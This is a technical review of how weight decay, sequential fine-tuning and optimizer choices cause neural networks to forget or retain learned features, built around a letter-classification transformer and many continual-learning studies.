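If a feature's loss is still on, the loss pushes back when decay weakens the answers. Two weights are enough to calculate where the two effects balance. Let s be the strength of a feature in the representation and a the readout weight that turns it into a score, so the score in favour of the right answer is as. Plain gradient descent with weight decay then minimizes

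log(1 + e^(−as)) + (λ/2)(a² + s²)

Let p = 1/(1 + e^(as)) be the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. Setting both derivatives to zero gives λa = ps and λs = pa. With positive weights, both equations hold only if a = s and p = λ, and therefore

s² = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

If the feature takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, s² is also the variance it contributes to the representation.

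| λ | Variance from the feature, s² | Probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 99.99% |

The balance is not very sensitive to λ. Weight decay that is a thousand times stronger leaves about a quarter of the variance. (From λ = 0.5 upwards, the only minimum is at zero and the feature disappears.)

This balance doesn't explain a late decline, because an active loss and weight decay together produce a plateau. If a = s at the start, the strength changes at the rate s(p − λ) in the limit of infinitely small training steps. A weak feature has a p above λ, so it grows until p drops to λ, then stays at that strength.

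AdamW balances the gradient against weight decay differently because it rescales the gradient. A weight stops changing when the size of m/√v equals λ times the size of the weight. For a typical initial weight of 0.09 and λ = 0.1, this value is 0.009, so an average gradient less than 1% of the gradient's typical size is enough to hold the weight in place. In the letter task, weight decay should therefore mostly shrink weights that have little effect on any active loss.

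### What could make a feature fall

A feature can shrink if something has pushed it above its balance. The growth in the staircase pattern could do this. Suppose λ is 0.01, the balance is at 4.60, and a feature's variance has risen to 9. The probability of the wrong answer is then about 0.0001, so the loss does little to counter weight decay, and the feature shrinks almost as fast as it would with its loss turned off. This would fit the timing in the decoder, where features grow while the network learns the new question and shrink once that growth is over.

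The feature and its readout can also start with unequal strengths. In the two-weight model, the difference s² − a² shrinks exponentially, at twice the rate of an unopposed weight. Starting from s = 3 and a = 1.5, again with λ = 0.01, the feature's variance falls from 9 to 4.60 while the readout weight grows, and the score stays between 4.5 and 4.8 throughout. Such a decline would hardly show in the accuracy or the loss. The decoder might well start from this kind of imbalance, because its features gain variance before their own losses are switched on, when their readouts are still untrained.

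Weight decay may also shrink surplus encodings, since a network can represent the same feature in several ways. If the readout doesn't use one of them, no gradient counteracts the decay, and its weights shrink at the full rate. If the readout uses it but gets only half as much score from weights of the same size, it shrinks at half that rate while the more efficient encoding replaces it. At least in this model, a second encoding that is just as efficient doesn't shrink at all, so redundancy alone doesn't cause shrinkage.

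The best-studied case of such pruning is *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. They worked out the algorithm it learned, which represents the numbers as rotations, and used it to divide training into phases. The network memorized the examples in the first 1,400 steps and had built the general algorithm by step 9,400. In the cleanup phase, which lasted until step 14,000, the memorized solution disappeared, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

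Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the general algorithm solves the task with smaller weights. Runs with less decay took much longer to generalize, and runs with no regularization never did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly describes grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing.

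This is good evidence that weight decay can remove an encoding while the loss is still being applied. It is less clear that cleanup would lower the curves in the letter task, which show variance on a separate test set. A memorized answer to one training string doesn't help separate new yes strings from new no strings, so losing it should mostly reduce unexplained variance. Weight decay could lower a feature's curve only by pruning an encoding that generalizes, such as an early detector for one of the letters.

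The two experiments also differ greatly in the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used α = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gives a memory of 1,000 steps. Their cleanup phase lasted about 4,600 steps, long enough for decay to remove 99% of any weight that no gradient maintained. At the letter task's learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the memory would be 100,000 steps with λ = 1 and a million steps with λ = 0.1.

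### The numbers for the letter-task transformer

The hyperparameter table for the 2024 experiments lists up to 10,000 passes through the training data for the letter task, or 320,000 steps at 32 steps per pass. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives αT = 3.2, so a weight subject only to decay would keep exp(−3.2λ) of its size over a full-length run.

The table doesn't give λ, and the run that added one feature at a time may not have lasted 10,000 passes. If it did, and its eight stages were equal, each had 1,250 passes. The variance in the following table is the square of the remaining weight, which is correct if a single layer of weights sets the feature's strength.

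| λ | Weight left after 1,250 passes | Variance left | Weight left after 10,000 passes | Variance left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 45% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 92% | 73% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.0001 | 99.996% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.94% |

These figures assume the software multiplies λ by the learning rate, as PyTorch does. They also assume no gradient opposes the decay, so they are upper limits on what direct shrinkage could remove from a single layer.

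Weight decay is a plausible explanation if λ = 0.1, because a stage of 1,250 passes could then remove up to 8% of a feature's variance, which might be visible in a curve averaged over 48 runs. With λ = 0.0001, direct shrinkage would be far too small to see. Removing 5% of a feature's variance would take a λ of at least 0.06 in a stage of 1,250 passes, or at least 0.008 in a stage of 10,000.

The threshold is also lower if a feature's strength depends on several layers in a row, because their shrinkage multiplies. With four such layers, a λ of about 0.016 would remove 5% of the feature's strength in 1,250 passes. Without knowing λ, the length of the stages or the size of the observed decline, we can't tell whether the numbers match. "Likely" seems a bit strong for an explanation that depends so much on an unreported setting.

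A sharper test than turning weight decay off would be to save the network when a decline begins and continue training from there with several values of λ. If direct shrinkage is the cause, the formula implies that the logarithm of the variance should fall at a rate proportional to λ, and for a single layer by no more than 2αλ per step. Any decline that remains at λ = 0 must have another cause, such as the losses for the other questions. Old features in the Vision Transformer that Masip and colleagues studied faded without any weight decay, so other causes do exist.

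### What layer normalization changes

The calculation so far assumes that smaller weights mean weaker features, but layer normalization can make this false. It subtracts the mean of the entries from the vector at each position, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so halving the whole vector does not change the result. The letter-task transformer applies layer normalization to the input of each attention or feed-forward block.

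Wang and Aitchison analyze the extreme case of a network whose outputs stay the same when all its weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Two AdamW runs on such a network with different learning rates produce the same outputs throughout training if the product of the learning rate α and the weight decay λ is the same in both, and if the initial weights and ε are scaled to match. Shrinking this network's weights doesn't weaken any feature and only makes each later step larger relative to the weights, much like a higher learning rate. Real transformers are only partly scale-invariant, because some of their weights don't feed into a normalization.

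For the measured variance, it matters whether the activations come from before or after the last normalization. Transformers of this type often have one more normalization just before the output, and Lampinen and colleagues don't say on which side of it they measured. The two-unit layer shows the difference, using a simplified normalization that only sets the length of each vector to 1:

| Representation | Variance from a and b, before normalization | Variance from a and b, after normalization |
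| --- | --- | --- |
| (3a, b) | 9 and 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| (2.4a, 0.8b) | 5.76 and 0.64 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| (3a, 0.8b) | 9 and 0.64 | 0.93 and 0.07 |

Shrinking both features by a fifth lowers their variance before normalization but not after it. If only b shrinks, its variance falls both before and after normalization, and a's variance after normalization rises by as much as b's falls.

If the 2024 curves show activations after a final normalization, uniform shrinkage of the earlier weights can't explain the decline. Uneven shrinkage could, and it is quite likely because weights with an active gradient shrink less than others. But then something else should rise as the feature falls, such as another feature, the unexplained variance or the mean vector that all strings share. Decay of the normalization's learned gains would lower all the curves together. Wang and Aitchison exempted the normalization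 layers from weight decay in their experiments, but Lampinen and colleagues don't report whether they did the same.

### Forgetting training examples

The most direct evidence that weight decay causes forgetting comes from language models. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a 124-million-parameter model between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training (a token is a word or part of a word), repeating some questions 144 times. They then continued training on other text and tracked how much lower the model's loss was on the inserted questions than on similar questions it had never seen. After 12.5 billion more tokens, the model was no more accurate on the inserted questions than on the others.

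One experiment tested the role of weight decay by continuing training from the same network with four values of the decay strength λ, keeping everything else the same. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. The plot for λ = 0.1 covers 62,500 steps, while the plot for the strongest decay covers only 120.

In all four runs, the advantage on the inserted questions disappeared faster than cumulative weight decay would predict. This makes sense if later updates also overwrite what the model has learned. In a run without weight decay, forgetting was still substantial but somewhat slower, and the advantage was still statistically significant after the same 12.5 billion tokens. So weight decay speeds up this kind of forgetting but isn't necessary for it.

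New data also seems to contribute to forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before the advantage was gone. The letter task is closer to this case because it uses the same 16,384 strings on every pass. It also keeps the old losses active, whereas the benchmark questions never reappeared in training. The fast forgetting in the language model therefore probably overstates how much an old feature in the transformer would be forgotten.

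The cumulative weight decay depends only on λ and the learning-rate schedule, so Bordt and colleagues could calculate it for models too large for their own experiments. In the open model OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. The same was true of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, assuming Meta used λ = 0.1. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

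They also tested forgetting directly in OLMo-7B by inserting four benchmarks into its training data partway through training. Average accuracy on these benchmarks rose by 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps.

These estimates are for individual training examples. A feature that remains useful can last much longer if later text keeps producing gradients for it, because new updates replace the early ones as they decay. Early updates also influence later training, and this influence can outlast their direct contribution to the weights, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge.

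The optimizer also affects the speed of forgetting in other ways. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, added a second running average of gradients to AdamW. The usual average puts half its weight on about the last six gradients, while the added one spreads half its weight over nearly 7,000. To measure forgetting, they trained on one extra batch of text at a chosen step and compared the loss on that batch with its loss in a run that never included it. With AdamW, the loss on the batch dropped sharply and then quickly rose. With the second average, it dropped less abruptly, rose more slowly, and was further below the comparison run at the end. Both optimizers apply weight decay by the same rule, so the slower forgetting seems to come from the reuse of old gradients.

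### Weight decay after the old losses are switched off

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (November 2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues come closer to testing what weight decay does to a representation. They trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They then deleted some of these expansion rules and continued training on strings that used only the remaining ones. This is close to sequential fine-tuning, because the loss no longer protects the deleted rules.

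The networks soon stopped producing strings with the deleted rules. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, they still represented it internally in nearly the same way as an equivalent rule they had kept. This similarity began to break down only after orders of magnitude more steps.

Luo and colleagues traced the slow loss of the deleted rules' representation to random noise in the updates. Under Adam with learning rate α, a steady gradient moves a weight by about αT in T steps, but noise with random signs moves it by only about α√T. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/α for a steady gradient and 1/α² for noise. When they varied the learning rate, the time taken to suppress the deleted rules scaled as 1/α, and the time taken to lose their representation scaled as 1/α².

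Adding weight decay left the fast suppression unchanged but could make the slow disappearance happen sooner. The representations disappeared after about 1/(αλ) steps if noise would have taken longer to destroy them. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero delayed the disappearance and could prevent it. This is strong evidence that weight decay can erase a representation that no training loss supports, on this timescale. The representation also eventually disappears without weight decay.

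Weight decay matters more relative to noise when the learning rate α is low. If α is ten times lower, noise takes a hundred times as long to do the same damage, but decay takes only ten times as long. Luo and colleagues mostly used α = 10⁻⁴, ten times the learning rate in the letter task.

The same formulas give a rough comparison for the letter task. Over 40,000 steps, or 1,250 passes, noise would move a weight by at most about 0.002, which is 2% of a typical initial weight. Decay with λ = 0.1 would shrink it by 4%. These effects are similar in size, but decay shrinks all weights together while noise moves them in random directions, so decay is the more likely cause of a systematic fall in variance. With λ = 0.0001, noise would have a much larger effect than decay.

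### Stronger decay can make features easier to read

A smaller representation isn't necessarily worse. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ (0.1 has become a common default). They trained linear probes to identify the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. The probes were generally more accurate at every layer when the model had been pretrained with stronger decay.

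Models trained with stronger weight decay had a smaller gap between their loss on the training text and on new text, so they retained less of the specific examples. Up to a point, they also learned new tasks better afterwards. For example, a model with a billion parameters had a slightly worse loss after pretraining with λ = 0.3 than with λ = 0.1, but performed better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

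These models had not been trained to report sentiment or topic, and Han and colleagues measured probe accuracy rather than variance. Still, the result suggests that a decline in variance need not mean a loss of information. Weight decay could shrink the letter-task features without making the answers less accurate, as with the shrunken feature in the two-unit layer.

### Weight decay as deliberate forgetting

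Some forgetting is useful when the right answers change over time. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) introduces FADE, a method that gives each weight its own decay rate λ and adjusts it during training to reduce the prediction error. The update rule doesn't multiply λ by the learning rate, so the effect of a past update on a weight fades over about 1/λ steps.

In the simplest test of FADE, a linear model predicted a target from 20 inputs. Only five of the inputs mattered, and every 20 steps the effect of one of those five changed sign. FADE's decay rates settled at about 0.9 for the irrelevant inputs and 0.02 for the relevant ones, so the weights kept what they had learned for about one step and 50 steps respectively. The average squared error was 3.63 with plain gradient descent, 2.73 with the best single decay rate and 1.65 with FADE. Adapting each weight's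 learning rate instead gave a slightly lower error of 1.49, and combining the two methods gave the lowest, 1.25.

They also trained a network on handwritten characters from 47 classes and shuffled the class labels every 2,500 images. The visual features remained useful after each shuffle, but the last layer, which reads them out, had to change. FADE, applied only to that layer, reached an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 61.2% for weight clipping, the best earlier method. A fixed decay rate on the last layer alone did almost as well, at 80.1%, but only with a well-chosen rate.

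In the letter task, by contrast, the right answers never change, so forgetting has no benefit. Applying weight decay to only some layers would still help explain the late decline. If decay on the readout alone left the decline in place, while decay on the earlier decoder weights alone made it steeper, the decline would come from shrinkage in the representation itself. If decay on the readout prevented the decline, the more likely explanation would be that the old losses were keeping the features large to make up for weaker readout weights.

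## What is lost when the old losses are switched off

Research on forgetting in neural networks began with a harsher case than the letter task, one where nothing in the loss protects the old answers. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums in which one of the numbers is 1, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7. Once it knew them all, they trained it only on the 17 sums with a 2. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% within ten, and to zero by the 15th.

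Researchers expected some disturbance because old and new sums use the same weights, but the speed of the collapse surprised them. McCloskey and Cohen distinguished ordinary interference from catastrophic interference by comparing networks with people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually, whereas a network on a similar task forgot them abruptly.

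### The two regimes compared

The addition experiment is an example of sequential fine-tuning. Its first steps after a switch are nearly the same as in incremental joint training, because a well-learned old loss has almost no gradient in either case. The difference comes afterwards:

| | Incremental joint training | Sequential fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What pulls an old feature back | The gradient of its own loss, once the answers get worse | No loss of its own; at most, a new task that happens to need it |
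| What weight decay does to it | Shrinks it until the old loss balances the decay | Keeps shrinking any weights that the new loss doesn't maintain |
| End state | One set of weights for all the features, if the network can fit them | Weights for the latest task, plus whatever old features survive |

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports on a language model that learned six sets of facts in turn. Without training material from earlier sets, the model kept only 19.3% of its recall of the first set after five later updates. When half of each update's training material came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%. Average recall over all the facts was still only about half of what joint training achieved, compared with a fifth without the old material. Rehearsal of this kind leaves less training for each new set, so it only approximates keeping every old loss at full strength.

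### Higher layers, or only the readout?

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the loss of accuracy on an earlier task mainly to changes in the higher layers, near the output. They trained image networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Freezing the lower layers after the first task hardly affected accuracy on the second, so the same low-level features could serve both. When no layers were frozen, the higher layers changed most, and resetting their weights to the values they had after the first task significantly improved accuracy on that task.

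Ramasesh and colleagues also compared the directions in which the representations varied most. After training on the second task, the higher layers represented the first task's images along directions closer to those of the second task than to the ones they had used before. Replaying old examples prevented much of this shift and left the two tasks' directions closer to perpendicular. In incremental joint training, old losses might therefore push new features away from the old ones as well as repair the old ones.

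But a changed representation can still hold the same information. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, repeated the two-task experiment with linear probes. They set the probe results for a ResNet beside the similarity scores from Ramasesh and colleagues, which use centered kernel alignment. A score of 1 means that the representations before and after the second task match:

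| Part of the network | Similarity | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| Third block | 0.88 | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| Fifth block | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| Last block | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

In the fifth block, similarity had fallen to 0.31, but the probe's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The network's own output accuracy fell from about 85% to 63.6%, a drop nearly four times the probe's loss in the last block. Most of the drop therefore came from the old readout no longer fitting the representation.

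The same happened over ten tasks of ten classes each. Output accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a new probe still reached 64.8%. Adding just five stored images per old class to the training data raised output accuracy by 31 points, to 52.1%, and probe accuracy by 9 points, to 74.2%. Making the network four times as wide instead barely changed output accuracy (21.2%) but raised probe accuracy to 70.5%.

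Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, measured how useful image networks' representations were for learning *new* tasks. They saw no catastrophic forgetting by this measure, and the representations kept improving as the networks trained on a sequence of tasks. But improvement was slower than under joint training, and the gap widened with the number of tasks.

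One experiment tracked individual features using regression tasks whose relevant features were known. The answers in odd-numbered tasks depended on one set of linear features of the input, and those in even-numbered tasks depended on another. The match between the weights of first-layer units and the first set of features improved during every odd task and worsened during every even one. It eventually levelled off at around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

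The inputs in the even tasks could still vary along the first set's directions, but that variation didn't affect the answers. In the feature-reader model's terms, the first set was uninformative, as old features are in the letter task. The damage is visible in the weights themselves, so a badly fitting readout can't explain it.

### Forgetting relative to what the task taught

A good probe result may also have little to do with the old task. Natural images have a lot in common, so a network that has never seen a particular class may still represent it well enough for a probe to recognize. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare the loss with the amount that the network gained by training on the task:

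relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy after later tasks) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% during a task and later falls to 62%. It has lost only 8 points, but those are 8 of the 10 points it had gained. The network's own output might start at 20%, which is chance for five classes:

| | Before the task | Just after it | After later tasks | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
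| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 60% | 70% | 62% | 8 | 80% |
| Output | 20% | 70% | 30% | 40 | 80% |

In absolute terms, the output looks five times as forgetful. In relative terms, there is no difference.

Hess and colleagues applied the measure to networks that learned 19 tasks of five image classes each. For all but the first few tasks, the representation and the output both lost close to 100% of their gains. For the first few tasks, and especially the very first, the representation kept a substantial part of its gain.

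They then checked whether this surviving part was a memory of the early tasks by training a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the first task, the network trained on it scored 23.4 percentage points higher on a probe for that task, but by the end of the sequence its lead was 0.1 points. For the next eight tasks, leads of 12 to 17 points shrank to between 0.2 and 2.3 points. So the network could have learned almost all of the surviving part from the other tasks alone.

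This also changes how to read the probe results from Davari and colleagues, most of which concern the first task in a sequence. They don't report the probe's accuracy before any training in the two-task experiment. If it was 60%, the 5.7 points lost in the last block were 22% of the gain from training. That is a mild loss, but only one later task could have caused forgetting.

The relative measure can also mislead when the original gain is small. If a probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 81% and falls back to 80%, relative forgetting is 100%, although almost nothing has happened. A noisy estimate of a small gain can even give a value above 100%. It therefore makes sense to report both measures, so that readers can use the absolute one to judge whether the old task can still be solved from the representation and the relative one to judge whether training on that task has left anything behind.

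Hess and colleagues show that forgetting also matters for later learning. They saved a copy of the network after each task and trained a probe on the combined representations of all the copies. Accuracy on a task that none of the copies had trained on improved by 27.4% from the end of the first task, compared with 9.3% for the single fine-tuned network. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting and representation learning are largely separate issues.

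For the letter task, the relative measure seems the better choice. Training on one question can't teach the network the answer to another, because the answers are independent, but it could still teach general skills, such as keeping track of letters and positions. If the old losses were off, the network would be much less likely to relearn an old feature from later questions than to relearn a feature shared by many photographs.

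The starting point would also vary between questions. Single letters predict an exact match much better than an odd count, so a probe for the exact match may do well before the network has trained on it. A fall to 75% could therefore be a small relative loss for one question and a large one for the other, depending on their starting points.

### Similar tasks and specialized units

Similarity between tasks can reduce forgetting or make it worse. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a ResNet on ten classes from the ImageNet photo collection and then on ten others. The classes were either animals or artifacts, meaning man-made objects:

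| First task | Second task | Drop for animals | Drop for artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | Animals | 8.9 points | – |
| Animals | Artifacts | 18.3 points | – |
| Artifacts | Artifacts | – | 28.8 points |
| Artifacts | Animals | – | 37.2 points |
| Both | Animals | 17.5 points | 15.3 points |
| Both | Artifacts | 20.6 points | 23.3 points |

In the first four rows, a similar second task does less damage. In the last two, it does more damage to the similar classes, although the differences are small relative to the spread between runs. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same reversal in smaller image datasets.

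Their explanation assumes that the second task trains only the last layer. A training step on a new input x′ then changes the old answer for an input x by

−η · Θ(x, x′) · (gradient of the new loss with respect to the output for x′)

where η is the learning rate and Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the two representations. The change is small if the representations hardly overlap. It is also small if the tasks are so alike that the network already does well on the new one, because the gradient is then small. As a crude illustration, let the overlap be s and the remaining error 1 − s. Their product, s(1 − s), is zero at both ends and largest at s = 0.5.

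A network trained first on both animals and artifacts must distinguish them, so it represents them differently, and learning more animals later causes less forgetting of the artifacts. Training on only one kind does not require this separation. To test this directly, Ramasesh and colleagues blended the second task's images with increasing amounts of the first task's. Forgetting was worst when the first task made up 10% to 20% of the blend.

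Later work attributed this peak to the reuse of specialized units, hidden units that each do a separate part of the job. If the new task is very different from the old one, the network uses idle units and leaves the old ones alone. If the tasks are very similar, reusing the old units does little harm. At intermediate similarity, the network reuses old units but has to change them, which does more harm.

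In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that units specialize. They analysed a network with two hidden units and a separate readout for each of two tasks, where one unit is enough for either task. If the first readout's weights start very unequal, one hidden unit tends to learn the first task and the other stays free. If the weights start equal, both units learn the same thing. The second task then has to reuse both, and forgetting falls as the tasks become more similar, rather than peaking at intermediate similarity.

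Specialization in the first task doesn't guarantee a peak either. A second readout with large, unequal starting weights can make the network reuse the old unit even when another is idle. Experiments with handwritten digits gave qualitatively similar results, but Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only small networks with random inputs.

In the perceptrons from the 2024 work, the hard feature mostly ended up in units that already carried the easy one. The initial weights may be partly responsible for this overlap, and so for some of the interference. The same might be true of the letter-task transformer. Its questions are alike in kind but have different targets, so they could fall near the middle of the similarity scale, though nobody has measured this.

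### Language models fine-tuned in sequence

How much a model forgets varies a great deal between language-model experiments. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies with drops of about 2% to 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Forgetting can be far greater on a specific fine-tuned task. *Forget About It* (2025) describes models with 3 and 11 billion parameters that learned a sequence of instruction tasks. After 2,000 steps, their loss on the first task was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on all the other tasks but not that one. This comparison resembles the left-out-task comparison by Hess and colleagues, but is measured at the output.

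In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people so that they could control exactly what it knew. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps, but brief retraining could restore most of the answers.

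Zheng and colleagues trace the damage to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token). Freezing these layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried without old data reached at most 22%. This seems to contradict the image experiments, where the lower layers stayed stable.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace part of the forgetting to the output end of the network, where the model scores each possible next token with its own vector, called an output embedding. They continued training English-language models on 40 million tokens of Korean text, froze one group of weights at a time, and measured how much of the forgetting disappeared. In five of six settings, 31% to 51% of it came from output embeddings with very small gradients, mostly those of tokens that were rare in the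 new text. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

Adam contributes to the forgetting. When a token is not the right answer, the loss pushes its score down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. For a token that never appears in the new text, this push is tiny but always in the same direction, so Adam rescales it to nearly a full-sized step. Increasing Adam's ε for the output embeddings alone limits this rescaling. In seven settings, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without making the models learn less Korean. Turning off weight decay made little difference, perhaps because the runs were short.

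Han and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements about where forgetting occurs largely to the use of correlational measures, such as how far the weights moved. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues also froze layers. The data probably matter more. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions instead of Korean text, most of the forgetting they could locate was in the feed-forward layers in the body of the network, and little was in the output embeddings. New biographies in the same language and question format are more like the English instructions than the Korean text.

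In the letter task, new answers don't compete with old ones, so switching off an old loss would remove its protection of the old answer without adding pressure against that answer. Fine-tuning on Korean removes the protection and also adds the pressure, so it might cause faster forgetting.

Outputs and representations can also change at very different speeds in language models. Luo and colleagues extended their artificial-grammar experiment to an eight-layer model pretrained on English and French passages. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French before step 100. Its representations of French sentences became hard to distinguish from those of the same tokens in random order only later. In larger code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw a similar delay only in some cases.

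*Represented but misread* (2026) reports comparable results for ordinary post-training. Probes for authorship, applied at the positions of the text, transferred from the original models to the post-trained ones with little loss. But at the last position, where the model produces its answer, the information became harder to decode in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. So part of an apparent readout problem can already be present in the representation that the readout receives.

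### Recovery without the old losses

An old skill can partly recover while training continues on new data alone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two sets of biographical facts, A and B, and then fine-tuned it only on new facts. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined.

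The same effect appears in a two-layer model in which all facts share part of their input. If the answers to the new facts are all in one half of the vocabulary, the first updates push the internal representations of all facts, old and new, in the same direction. This shift favours answers in that half over the answers to the old facts (A), which are in the other half. The differences between the old facts' representations remain almost unchanged.

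Normalization then causes training to reverse the shift. Suppose the part of a representation that identifies a fact has length 1 and the shared shift has length s. After the representation is normalized to length 1, the identifying part has length 1/√(1 + s²), which is 0.32 for s = 3 and 0.89 for s = 0.5. Once the network has learned the individual new facts, a large shift obscures them too, so training on the *new* loss shrinks the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Without normalization, the model's recall of A never recovered. Smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate throughout and cause the later erosion.

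Recovery is therefore weaker evidence for active old losses in the 2024 experiment than it seems. The letter-task transformer also uses normalization and shares weights between questions. But this mechanism requires a new question to push all the answers to one side, which shouldn't happen when yes and no are equally common for every letter question. An active old loss is still the simpler explanation.

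### Which parts of the pattern are catastrophic forgetting

The temporary drop in variance explained after each new letter question probably has the same cause as the start of catastrophic forgetting, but it is not a collapse in McCloskey and Cohen's sense. Even a brief collapse would require the old answers to become wrong, which Lampinen and colleagues do not report.

The end state is clearly different. In a made-up example, if a feature explains 1% of the variance before its own stage, 5% just after it and 6% at the end of the run, its relative forgetting is (5 − 6)/(5 − 1), or −25%. The staircase pattern implies a negative value for any feature that explains more variance at the end of the run than just after its own stage. Sequential fine-tuning of image networks gave values near 100% for most tasks, though for probe accuracy rather than variance.

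Late decay looks more like the slow erosion in language models, but it too is less severe than catastrophic forgetting as long as the old loss is on and can stop the decay. With the old loss off, the feature could keep decaying until it was gone, as happened to the deleted grammar rules.

Davidson and Mozer's copying test would also give the cleanest comparison here. A copy of the letter-task network trained on the new loss alone should at first lose accuracy almost in step with the original. The later gap between the two, in both probe accuracy and output accuracy, would measure what the old losses preserve.

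## Whether a forgotten feature can be recovered

When a network stops outputting a feature correctly, the readout may no longer fit the representation, the feature may have become too weak, or it may be gone. The output can be equally wrong in all three cases, so telling them apart requires tests of more than the output.

### Tests for the three states

| Test | Readout no longer fits | Feature present but weak | Feature gone |
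| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New linear readout on the frozen network | Works | Works poorly or fails | Chance |
| Nonlinear probe | Works | Often works | Chance |
| The same probes with noise added to the activations | Work | Fail | Chance |
| Relearning speed | Fast | In between | Usually no faster than in a matched network that never learned the feature |

A failed probe doesn't prove that a feature is gone, since a more flexible probe might still detect it. When a probe succeeds, its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on an old task fell from 54.8% to zero, and training a new linear readout on the frozen network brought it back to 41.5%. This rules out a complete loss only if a readout trained the same way would do worse on a network that had never trained on the task.

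*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes such a baseline for networks made to forget one class of photographs. After one of the forgetting methods, a linear probe still recognized 46.0% of the images in that class. But the result was close to that for a network retrained without the class, so it is not evidence that the forgetting method left a memory of the class behind.

Both kinds of damage can occur together. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that probes for an old image task lost accuracy after the network was trained on a new task. Mapping the new representation linearly onto the old one restored most of that accuracy, but restored all of it for only one of the training methods. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that a few stored examples are enough to keep old classes separable in the representation, but that many more are needed to keep the readout aligned.

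### Repairing an output with one number

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace every feature. The input is a list of 16 numbers, each of which is zero 90% of the time and otherwise between 0.2 and 1. An encoder E compresses the list into four numbers, h = Ex, and a readout tries to restore it:

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature's vector is a column of E. In the main experiment, features A and B have vectors of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions.

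Once the readout had learned to restore the list, the researchers added a penalty on B's output and continued training with the encoder fixed. Training mostly pushed B's value below zero, where ReLU outputs zero, although shrinking an optimal output to 1/17 of its size would have minimized the new loss and preserved the ranking of inputs.

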